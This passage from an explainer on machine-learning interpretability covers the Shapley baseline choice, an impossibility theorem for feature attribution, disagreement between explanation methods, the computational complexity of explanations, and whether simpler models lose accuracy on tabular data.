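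The scores also vary by chance because the artificial cases are random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs as SHAP's did. More samples reduce this variation, but they can't correct for a neighbourhood that covers the wrong range.

### The choice of baseline

Shapley values have no bandwidth, but they depend on the reference person or dataset, also called the baseline. In a linear model, only an input's own difference from the baseline affects its score. In a nonlinear model, the score can change although that difference stays the same. The following baselines all have an income of 4:

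| Baseline | Its score under N | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 6 years | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| No missed payments, 3 years | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| One missed payment, 6 years | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |

The first two baselines have the same payment record, yet the score for the missed payment doubles from one to the other, and the score for years at address changes sign. The lender would approve all three baseline applicants under N, so comparing the applicant with someone who would be approved does not determine which explanation to give. A lender could choose a baseline to draw attention away from one input.

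*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists common baselines, including all zeros, the average case, random training cases and, for images, a blurred version of the picture. All zeros is a strange choice for loans because it compares the refused applicant with someone who has no income, so income counts as +1.2 in the applicant's favour.

Analysts who use a group as the baseline must also decide how to fill in the absent inputs. They can draw the values independently of the inputs that are present, or draw only values that are realistic given those inputs. The two options agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Drawing independently can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years at the same address, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Drawing realistic values avoids this, but an input can then get credit because it carries information about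 another input.

Similar choices arise for images. A method might cover part of a picture and record how the output changes, and the result depends on the size of the covered part and the colour of the cover. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies such settings for models that detect floods in radar images. It counts differences between settings of the same method as disagreement, just like differences between methods.

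### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large class of attributions can be useless for inferring how a model reacts to changes. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method gives scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. A linear method, roughly speaking, gives a sum of models the sum of their scores, though the model it explains may be nonlinear. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

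The theorem also assumes that the class of models is moderately rich. Roughly, a model's behavior near the case must not restrict its behavior further away, where the baseline lies. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the case, for example that another year at the address raises the score or that it lowers it. Under each hypothesis, any decision rule they use has a worst-case accuracy, which is how often it is right for the model where it is right least often. By the theorem, the two worst-case accuracies add up to at most 1, a total they could already reach by tossing a coin, which is right half the time under either hypothesis.

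Two lenders use different models, and both compare an applicant who has four years at their address with a reference applicant who has ten years and otherwise equal inputs. Near four years, the first model's score rises by 0.1 per year and the second's falls by 0.1 per year, but in both models the score at ten years is 0.7 lower than at four. A complete attribution method must account for the full +0.7 difference between the applicant and the reference. Only years at address differs, so it gets +0.7 in both models. The applicant can't tell from this number whether staying another year would help. Changing the curves beyond five years could produce any other number without changing the effect of that extra year. Additive models have this problem too, because it doesn't require an interaction between inputs.

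Bilodeau and colleagues show that the limit also applies to recourse (finding a change that would improve someone's result) and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Their tests on eight datasets suggest that the problem affects ordinary trained networks and that its severity depends on the baseline.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, so dividing an input's score by its difference from the baseline gives its weight. It also does not apply to the gradient, which isn't complete and by definition gives the right answer for very small changes. LIME isn't complete in general either, so the theorem doesn't show whether LIME is reliable. And because the theorem is about worst-case models, an attribution may still be informative about a particular network, but its user would need some other reason to believe so.

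The theorem also doesn't prevent people from finding out how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For the refused applicant, a single run of N with five years instead of four gives 0.2, which can't be inferred from the Shapley value of −0.7. This method is easy for one input at a time but takes a lot of computation when the question involves many inputs at once.

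Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The Shapley value has both properties, but having both does not make an attribution informative about local behaviour.

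### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the raw numbers differed, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods.

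Krishna and colleagues then measured this kind of disagreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case). They used two tabular datasets, one dataset of news texts, and one of images.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants which has seven inputs per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed less on text, where for most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words appeared in the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single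 pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Disagreement for neural networks was generally similar to that for logistic regression, or stronger.

In another study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They judged the explanations mostly or completely different in 68% of their answers. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. They often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation better matched their intuition. The last reason is worrying because an explanation that matches intuition is of little use for discovering strange behavior in a model.

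Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This percentage is based on only the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that attributions can also differ substantially between models that make the same predictions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models. L and N, for example, agree on both loan applicants' scores, but their Shapley values differ because the calculation also uses combinations of inputs that neither applicant has, such as one missed payment and six years.

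Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof about this second kind of disagreement. Strongly correlated inputs can swap ranks after retraining, much as their weights can change in a linear model. No ranking can then match every equally good model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. This gives a scientist a more stable picture of the data, but it is less suitable for a refused applicant, whose refusal came from one particular model.

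### Different questions or wrong answers

The methods may only appear to disagree, because each computes a different quantity. The COMPAS results support this view. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures the effect of a change, and the second measures a contribution relative to a baseline. Even a linear model has separate numbers for these. In L, years at address has a weight of 0.1 and contributes −0.2 to the refused applicant's score gap.

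*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that several popular methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, all fit a linear model to the original one. They differ in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure the error. If the original model is linear, a good fit recovers the same weights in every neighbourhood. If it is nonlinear, the weights can depend on the neighbourhood, and therefore on the choice of method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct without first specifying the assumptions.

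Few users specify them. The data scientists in the interviews knew the numbers had different meanings but still expected every method to give the same ranking. If a lender tells an applicant "years at address: −0.7", the applicant can't tell whether another year would help, and most people would probably guess, wrongly, that many more years would be needed.

The reply also doesn't cover every failure. Differences between repeated runs of LIME, for example, come from chance. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared pairs of similarly accurate models and checked whether LIME and SHAP captured the direction of change when an input changed. Both failed in about 14% of the pairs to which the test applied. According to the paper, this suggests that the methods identify the top features correctly in most cases, but someone contesting a decision would want to know whether their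 case is an exception.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement may make a model easier to describe, but two methods can agree and both miss N's threshold, as they would if both looked only at tiny changes. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as information about the model. For N, the gap between a gradient of 0.1 and a surrogate slope of 0.6 is a good reason to look for a jump nearby.

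General tests of explanation quality have not settled which method to prefer. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with relevant evaluation metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They note that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare against, because having one would require knowing how the model reaches its output. A narrower question, such as whether one more year at the address would change the decision, has a correct answer that anyone who can run the model can check.

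## The computational cost of explaining linear and nonlinear models

A lender can run model N once to find out whether one more year at the address would change the decision. Questions about many inputs at once can take far more runs. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has over a billion possible cases, and an analyst might have to consider all of them to find the shortest list of facts that guarantees a refusal. A shortcut exists for some types of model but almost certainly not for others.

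Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, formalized this difference. They call one type of model more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to a lower class of computational difficulty for the first type. They found that this definition mostly agrees with the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, but that one of the questions they studied is as hard for linear models as for neural networks.

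### Four questions about a small linear model

All inputs and outputs in their comparison are 0 or 1. Their linear model, the perceptron, outputs 1 if its score is at least zero and 0 otherwise, just as models L and N approve or refuse a loan. Take a perceptron with the score

5x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄ − 4

and the input (1, 1, 0, 1). The score is 5 + 3 − 0 + 1 − 4 = 5, so the output is 1. Barceló and colleagues ask four questions about such a case:

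- What is the smallest number of inputs that someone must flip to change the output?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, that is, the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this output?
- Is a given set of inputs a sufficient reason?
- If some inputs have fixed values, how many combinations of the other inputs give an output of 1? They call this question counting completions.

For the perceptron, most of the answers follow from how much flipping each input lowers the score. Flipping x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers it by 5, flipping x₂ lowers it by 3, and flipping x₄ lowers it by 1. Flipping x₃ from 0 to 1 lowers it by 2. These reductions add up, and the output stays at 1 as long as they total no more than 5.

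To find the smallest sufficient reason, the analyst frees as many inputs as possible, starting with those that can move the score least toward the threshold. Freeing x₄ and x₃ can move it by at most 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Freeing x₂ as well could move it by 6, enough to change the prediction, and freeing any other three inputs could move it even further. So at most two inputs can be free, and the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs, for example x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

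To find the smallest change that alters the output, the analyst starts instead with the input whose flip lowers the score most. Flipping x₁ lowers the score to exactly 0, which still gives an output of 1. Flipping x₂ as well lowers it to −3, so the smallest change is two flips. Even with thousands of inputs, a computer only has to sort them by how much each flip lowers the score.

The order in which a program frees inputs can change the size of the sufficient reason it finds. If it frees x₁ first, it uses up all 5 points and can't free anything else, which leaves x₂, x₃ and x₄. This reason is *subset-minimal*, meaning that no input can be dropped from it, but a smaller sufficient reason exists.

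Sorting doesn't help with counting completions, because the count depends on how many combinations of the other inputs stay within the limit, not only on whether the worst one does. If x₁ is fixed at 1, seven of the eight combinations give an output of 1, and the exception is x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0.

### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the computing time grows with their size. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. Deciding whether three flips are enough to change the perceptron's output is in P.

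*NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is whether flipping three of a neural network's inputs can change its output. Given the right three inputs, anyone can confirm the answer by running the network once, though finding them may take very long. *coNP* contains the problems for which evidence for a "no" can be checked in polynomial time, such as whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason, which a single counterexample can disprove.

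The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" An example is whether some set of three inputs fixes a network's output for every combination of the others. Even when given the right set, a person has no quick way to confirm it. *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many input combinations give an output of 1. Researchers widely believe the hardest of these are harder than the problems in the second level.

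A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, note that most researchers believe they do. If P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

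### The comparison of model types

Barceló and colleagues assigned each question to a complexity class for each of three types of model. The decision diagrams they studied generalize decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
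| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

All four questions are easier to answer for decision diagrams than for neural networks. Three of them are also easier for perceptrons, but counting completions is #P-complete for both perceptrons and neural networks. A linear score therefore doesn't make every question about a model easy to answer.

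Neither perceptrons nor decision diagrams are easier to explain overall. Counting is easy in a decision diagram because a computer can add up the cases from the leaves upwards. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is NP-hard even for an ordinary decision tree. Artelt and colleagues list decision trees as easy in their overview of this question, but that is true only for subset-minimal reasons.

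Counting completions for a perceptron amounts to the well-known problem of counting the sets of items that fit into a knapsack with a weight limit. In the example, the items weigh 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the limit is 5. Eight of the 16 possible sets fit, so the perceptron outputs 1 for half of all inputs.

The puzzle is much easier when the weights are small whole numbers. A computer can then go through the inputs one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each possible score. With 100 inputs and weights between −10 and 10, it tracks at most about a thousand scores instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the count for any perceptron to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, neither shortcut works for neural networks, so in practice linear models keep an advantage in counting that the table doesn't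 show.

The table also doesn't distinguish between shallow and deep networks, because all of these hardness results apply even to networks with few layers. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues found that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on a further unproved assumption and a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

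### Why sorting fails when inputs interact

Sorting works for a perceptron because each input's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other inputs. This isn't true of model N, where inputs interact. The reference applicant, with an income of 4, no missed payments and 6 years at the address, gets a score of 0.7. Suppose missed payments can be 0 or 1 and years at the address can fall to 0.

Sorting would lead to the wrong conclusion that income alone guarantees approval. Letting only missed payments vary doesn't lower the score, because they don't count after six years at the same address. Letting only the years vary lowers the score by at most 0.6, from 0.7 to 0.1. These reductions add up to less than 0.7, so sorting would leave both inputs free. But with one missed payment and no years at the address, the score is −0.9 and the lender refuses the loan.

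When inputs interact, the combined effect of a set of inputs on the output can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The analyst may then have to examine whole sets, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. For a neural network, even checking one subset is coNP-complete.

### Additive models

In an additive model, inputs don't interact in the score, so sorting still works if the analyst can find how far each curve can lower the score. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of this step depends on the possible values of the inputs and on how the model represents its curves.

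If each input has a short list of possible values, a computer can try them all, so finding the smallest change and finding the smallest sufficient reason are both in P for every kind of curve. A computer can't try every value if inputs can be any real number, or any whole number in a very large range. Both problems are still in P for splines, which are curves made of simple polynomial pieces, because a formula gives the lowest point of each piece. When each curve is itself a neural network or an ensemble of boosted trees, just finding its lowest point can be intractable, and both problems become hard.

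This dependence on the input values is specific to additive models. Bassan and colleagues found no such difference for ordinary decision trees, tree ensembles or neural networks. Developers can make explanations of additive models easy to compute by dividing each input's range into a few bins before training, as many already do.

Another of their results concerns redundant inputs, which never affect the output. Suppose the perceptron above has a constant of −4.5 instead of −4. The weight of x₄ is still 1, but x₄ is redundant because flipping it doesn't change the output in any of the 16 possible cases. When inputs have a short list of values, deciding whether an input is redundant is coNP-complete for every kind of additive model. The problem is equivalent to deciding whether a shareholder with a few votes can ever affect the result of a ballot. For smooth curves and continuous inputs, the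 problem is in P, because an input is then redundant only if its curve is zero everywhere.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) makes the sorting approach practical for additive models whose curves are neural networks. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The verifier narrows down the lowest point of each curve only until the inputs can be sorted by how much each could lower the model's output. A binary search through the sorted list then finds the smallest sufficient reason. With 1,000 inputs, this search needs about ten checks, while trying to remove one input at a time needs 1,000.

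They also warn against relying on plots of the curves. A plot connects a finite number of sampled points, so it can miss a narrow dip between them. In an example with credit data, a user might conclude that one input guarantees a positive result, even though small changes in either of two others could reverse it.

### A few interactions restore the full difficulty

Additive models leave out interactions, which can make them less accurate. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, add terms that depend on several inputs. The *order* of such a model is the number of inputs in its largest term, so a model with terms for pairs has order 2. They prove that for some fixed order, which doesn't grow with the number of inputs, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as for an unrestricted neural network (hard for the second level of the polynomial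 hierarchy). They don't prove that the problem is this hard at order 2.

The problem is easier when inputs interact only within small groups. If x₁ interacts only with x₂, and x₃ only with x₄, a computer can treat each pair as a separate unit, and the number of calls to a verifier or optimization program grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But if x₂ also interacts with x₃, all four inputs form one group, and the method is efficient only while the largest group stays small.

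The other option is to require a *strongly sufficient* reason, which must guarantee the output even if an input that appears in several terms could take a different value in each. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate this with a score that is the sum of two terms, both of which depend on x₂. When x₂ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when x₂ is 1, they are 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so an ordinary sufficient reason can leave x₂ out. Under the stronger requirement, x₂ could be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which gives −2 − 2 = −4, so the reason must include x₂. A strongly sufficient reason always guarantees the output, but it can be longer than necessary.

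Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, using models with terms for pairs of inputs. They compared the methods with two programs that find subset-minimal reasons by starting with all inputs and removing one at a time. The method for small groups gave the shortest reasons on all nine datasets, though the difference was negligible on the breast cancer dataset, and it was the fastest on seven. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, its reasons contained 21% of the inputs on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the other two programs. It took about 12 minutes per case, while those programs took at least 50. The method for strongly sufficient reasons was the fastest on eight datasets but gave the shortest reasons on only four.

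These guarantees hold only when the free inputs stay close to their original values, within a distance of 0.1 in the main tests. A refused applicant who learns that three facts determined the refusal might wrongly conclude that no change to the rest of the application could have altered the decision. Refaeli and colleagues also acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest neural networks.

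### Shapley values

How hard Shapley values are to compute depends on which output they explain. Bassan and colleagues (2025) studied additive models, which sum one curve per input. They found that Shapley values for a numerical prediction can be computed in polynomial time if the curves are splines or each input has a short list of possible values. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so each input's Shapley value is the height of its curve at that input minus the curve's average height. Computing Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision by the same models is #P-complete.

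The threshold causes this difference because it makes inputs interact in their effect on the decision even when they don't interact in the score. In the perceptron with a constant of −4, flipping x₄ alone leaves the output at 1, but flipping it after x₁ changes the output to 0. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the score, as in the earlier calculations for model L, but the applicant then doesn't learn how much each input contributed to the refusal.

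Converting a linear model's score to a probability can also make Shapley values hard to compute. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that when inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. For linear regression, this average is easy to compute because it equals the output for the average inputs. For the probabilities from a logistic regression, computing the exact average is #P-hard even if all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

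The computational cost also depends on how absent inputs are treated. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Shapley values. *Baseline* Shapley values take absent inputs from a single reference case, while the other two use a group of cases. *Interventional* Shapley values draw absent inputs independently of the present ones, and *conditional* Shapley values draw only values that are realistic given the present ones.

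For linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, the baseline and interventional versions can be computed in polynomial time, even when the inputs depend on each other in fairly complicated ways. The conditional version, which avoids impossible combinations of inputs, is NP-hard for the same models, including linear regression, when the distribution comes from an ordinary dataset.

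Van den Broeck and colleagues found that when inputs are dependent, the conditional version can be hard to compute even for a model that just returns the value of one input. The other inputs also get credit because they carry information about that one, and how much they add depends on which inputs are already present. Because the model is so simple, the difficulty must come from the data.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that even the baseline version is hard to compute for neural networks and for tree ensembles that vote on a class. Common software therefore either estimates the values for these models or uses a version that is easier to compute. Estimates can be good enough to find the most important inputs, but they lack the guarantee of an exact calculation.

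### Worst cases and human understanding

All these hardness results concern the worst case. An NP-hard question can still be easy for most models that people train, and for any model that is small enough. A neural network with seven yes-or-no inputs has only 128 input combinations, so a computer can answer all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions by trying every one. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice.

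Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual even roughly close to the best one for neural networks, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no inputs. The best counterfactual is the one that best balances reaching the desired output against changing little. This result concerns the worst case. They also report that programs without any guarantee often find useful counterfactuals, and they recommend studying average cases. For a refused applicant, a change they can manage that leads to approval may be good enough even if a smaller one exists, but a claim that no smaller change would work needs a guarantee.

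Sufficient reasons may also be too strict to be useful. A single rare exception can require adding another input to the reason, which can make it very long. A common remedy is to accept a reason that guarantees the output only with high probability. In the perceptron, x₁ = 1 alone gives an output of 1 in seven of eight cases, so it would meet a threshold of 85%.

This remedy makes explanations shorter but not necessarily easier to find. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for decision trees, finding even a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard, whereas finding a strict one takes polynomial time. One difficulty is that fixing another input can lower the probability. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the perceptron outputs 1, but fixing x₃ = 1 lowers the share of cases with that output from 8 in 16 to 3 in 8. On average over all people, however,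 fixing more inputs never lowers the probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz use this fact to show that finding a subset-minimal global reason takes polynomial time even for a neural network, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. A global reason describes the model's usual behaviour and may not hold for a particular applicant.

An answer that is easy for a computer to find can still mean little to a person. Sorting finds the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model with 10,000 inputs almost instantly, but that reason may contain thousands of inputs. The formal comparison also leaves out whether the inputs have a plain meaning and whether a person could follow the calculation.

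Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how far a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about interpretability, a subjective concept, and do not claim to have found the right definition of it. They note that the ranking of models depends on the choice of questions. Decision trees rank above linear models for exact counting but below them for finding the smallest sufficient reason.

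## Whether simpler models predict less well

Many developers use neural networks and tree ensembles even though these models are hard to explain. They argue that complex models predict better, that patients and borrowers need accuracy more than clarity, and that a post-hoc method can explain the model anyway. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) state the underlying trade-off: for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa.

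How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the task. The loss is large for images, sound and text. For data in tables, such as loan applications, it ranges from nothing to a great deal, and additive models lose much less than linear ones.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known attack on the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that courts and hospitals should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which she defines as models that are either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by their owners. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, she writes, logistic regression and short rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks and boosted trees.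 A widely used diagram from the American defence research agency DARPA shows the trade-off as a smooth curve from clear models to accurate ones, but Rudin points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that is based on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives.

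An algorithm called CORELS found these three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it in under a minute for the Florida data.

The comparison is a strong argument against paying for a secret score. It is weaker evidence about nonlinear models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as accurately as interpretable ones, for many definitions of reoffending.

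Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for data-entry errors, a practical advantage that tests on clean data don't measure. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake 73% of the time, and a form with three entries only 3% of the time.

Rudin's other main example is her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. Its most accurate models in the end were sparse and used inputs constructed along the way. Rudin concludes that interpretability can improve accuracy. This is one project, though, and a team could also use the improved inputs in a boosted tree.

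### Many models with nearly equal accuracy

Rudin's examples would be less surprising if most datasets allowed many different models with about the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the *Rashomon set* as the set of almost equally accurate models. A model f belongs to it if

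error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

Under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model with similar accuracy exists. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains this geometrically, treating models as points with similar models close together. If the set is large enough to contain a ball of models around a complicated polynomial, the ball may also contain a polynomial of lower degree. The argument requires that simple functions approximate the complicated ones well enough.

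*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connects the size of the Rashomon set to noise, meaning variation in the outcome that the inputs can't predict. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Complicated models then fit chance patterns and do worse on held-back examples, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as accurate as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that an even simpler class is then likely to contain models of about the same accuracy. According to Semenova and colleagues, this fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, is often large for data on criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education.

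The loan models L and N show a more direct effect of noise. Suppose N predicts every applicant's repayment correctly and L decides differently for 5% of applicants, so L is right 95% of the time. Now suppose that job losses, windfalls and other chance events reverse the outcome for a random 40% of applicants. N is then right 60% of the time, and L 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59% of the time. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to one, a difference a lender could easily miss in a test on 1,000 applicants, even though the models still decide differently for 5% of applicants.

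Crook and colleagues object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are large in every domain, or that large sets always contain a simple model. The work on noise gives a good reason to expect large sets where outcomes are noisy, but it doesn't cover other cases. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* acknowledges that cases with extremely small sets are easy to construct. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can take too long. Finding an optimal decision tree, for example, is NP-hard. A tree that needs thousands of branches to be accurate is also no longer interpretable.

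A simple model also doesn't have to be linear. In the XOR example, where the target is 1 if two coins differ, a linear model can get at most three of the four cases right, while a decision tree that splits on one coin and then the other gets all four right.

### Accuracy on tabular data

The most careful current comparison is TabArena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or too few examples. The 51 datasets cover subjects from credit card default to the strength of concrete.

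The table gives results as of October 2026 from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). An explainable boosting machine is an additive model whose curves come from boosting small trees, usually with some added terms for pairs of inputs. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. They take a new dataset's labelled examples as input and predict new cases without further training.

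| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average error gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive, with pairs | 1254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1400 | 16.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1859 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1957 | 4.4% |

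The foundation models ran with default settings, and the other entries are tuned ensembles. Elo ratings, which come from chess, show how often one model beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%, and an untuned random forest has a rating of 1000 by definition. The error gap measures the size of the differences. On each dataset it equals

(model's error − best model's error) / model's error

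so a gap of 20% means that the best model's error is a fifth lower.

Linear models predict clearly less well than boosted trees, but the explainable boosting machine makes up most of the difference. By a rough calculation from the average gaps, the boosting machine's error is about 17% below that of linear models, and the error of boosted trees is only 4 to 5% lower still. Elo counts a narrow win as much as a clear one, so the boosting machine would beat LightGBM in only about 29% of comparisons despite the small difference in error.

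Foundation models have widened the gap again. The explainable boosting machine's error gap has grown from 14.4% in Erickson and colleagues' first leaderboard, from June 2025, to 20.6% now, mainly because its competitors have improved. Kumo-Tabular's error is now roughly 17% below the boosting machine's. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports similar figures for its own model, with a rating of 1866 and a gap of 7.0%. These models are also harder to explain than boosted trees, since each prediction depends on a large network and on the whole table of training examples.

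The gap is also larger when the target is a number. The boosting machine is 114 points behind LightGBM on the 38 datasets with categorical targets and 365 points behind on the 13 with numerical targets, where the rating of linear models falls to 435. Several of the numerical targets are physical quantities, such as the noise of an aerofoil or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The inputs may determine these more closely than they determine whether a person repays a loan, which would fit the theory about noise. But the benchmark did not test that theory, and it measures error differently for numbers and categories.

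Simple models do well on some datasets even though their average rank is poor. Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes tests on later time periods and on new groups of cases. On its classification datasets, linear models and random forests have nearly the same average rank, about 29th of 41. But linear models do much better on a second kind of average that gives more weight to very high ranks (16.6 against 22.0). So linear models must rank near the top on some datasets and near the bottom on others.

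These tables do not include neural additive models, whose curves are small neural networks. Refaeli and colleagues report that versions of these models with interactions were significantly more accurate than standard ones on their nine datasets.

Rudin could fairly object that the benchmark leaves out the construction of new inputs, which made the difference in New York. Erickson and colleagues didn't construct any, and they acknowledge that doing so could change the ranking. The tables also omit short rule lists like the one from Florida. They show what a developer can expect when using a dataset as it stands, which is common but not what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

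### Images, sound and text

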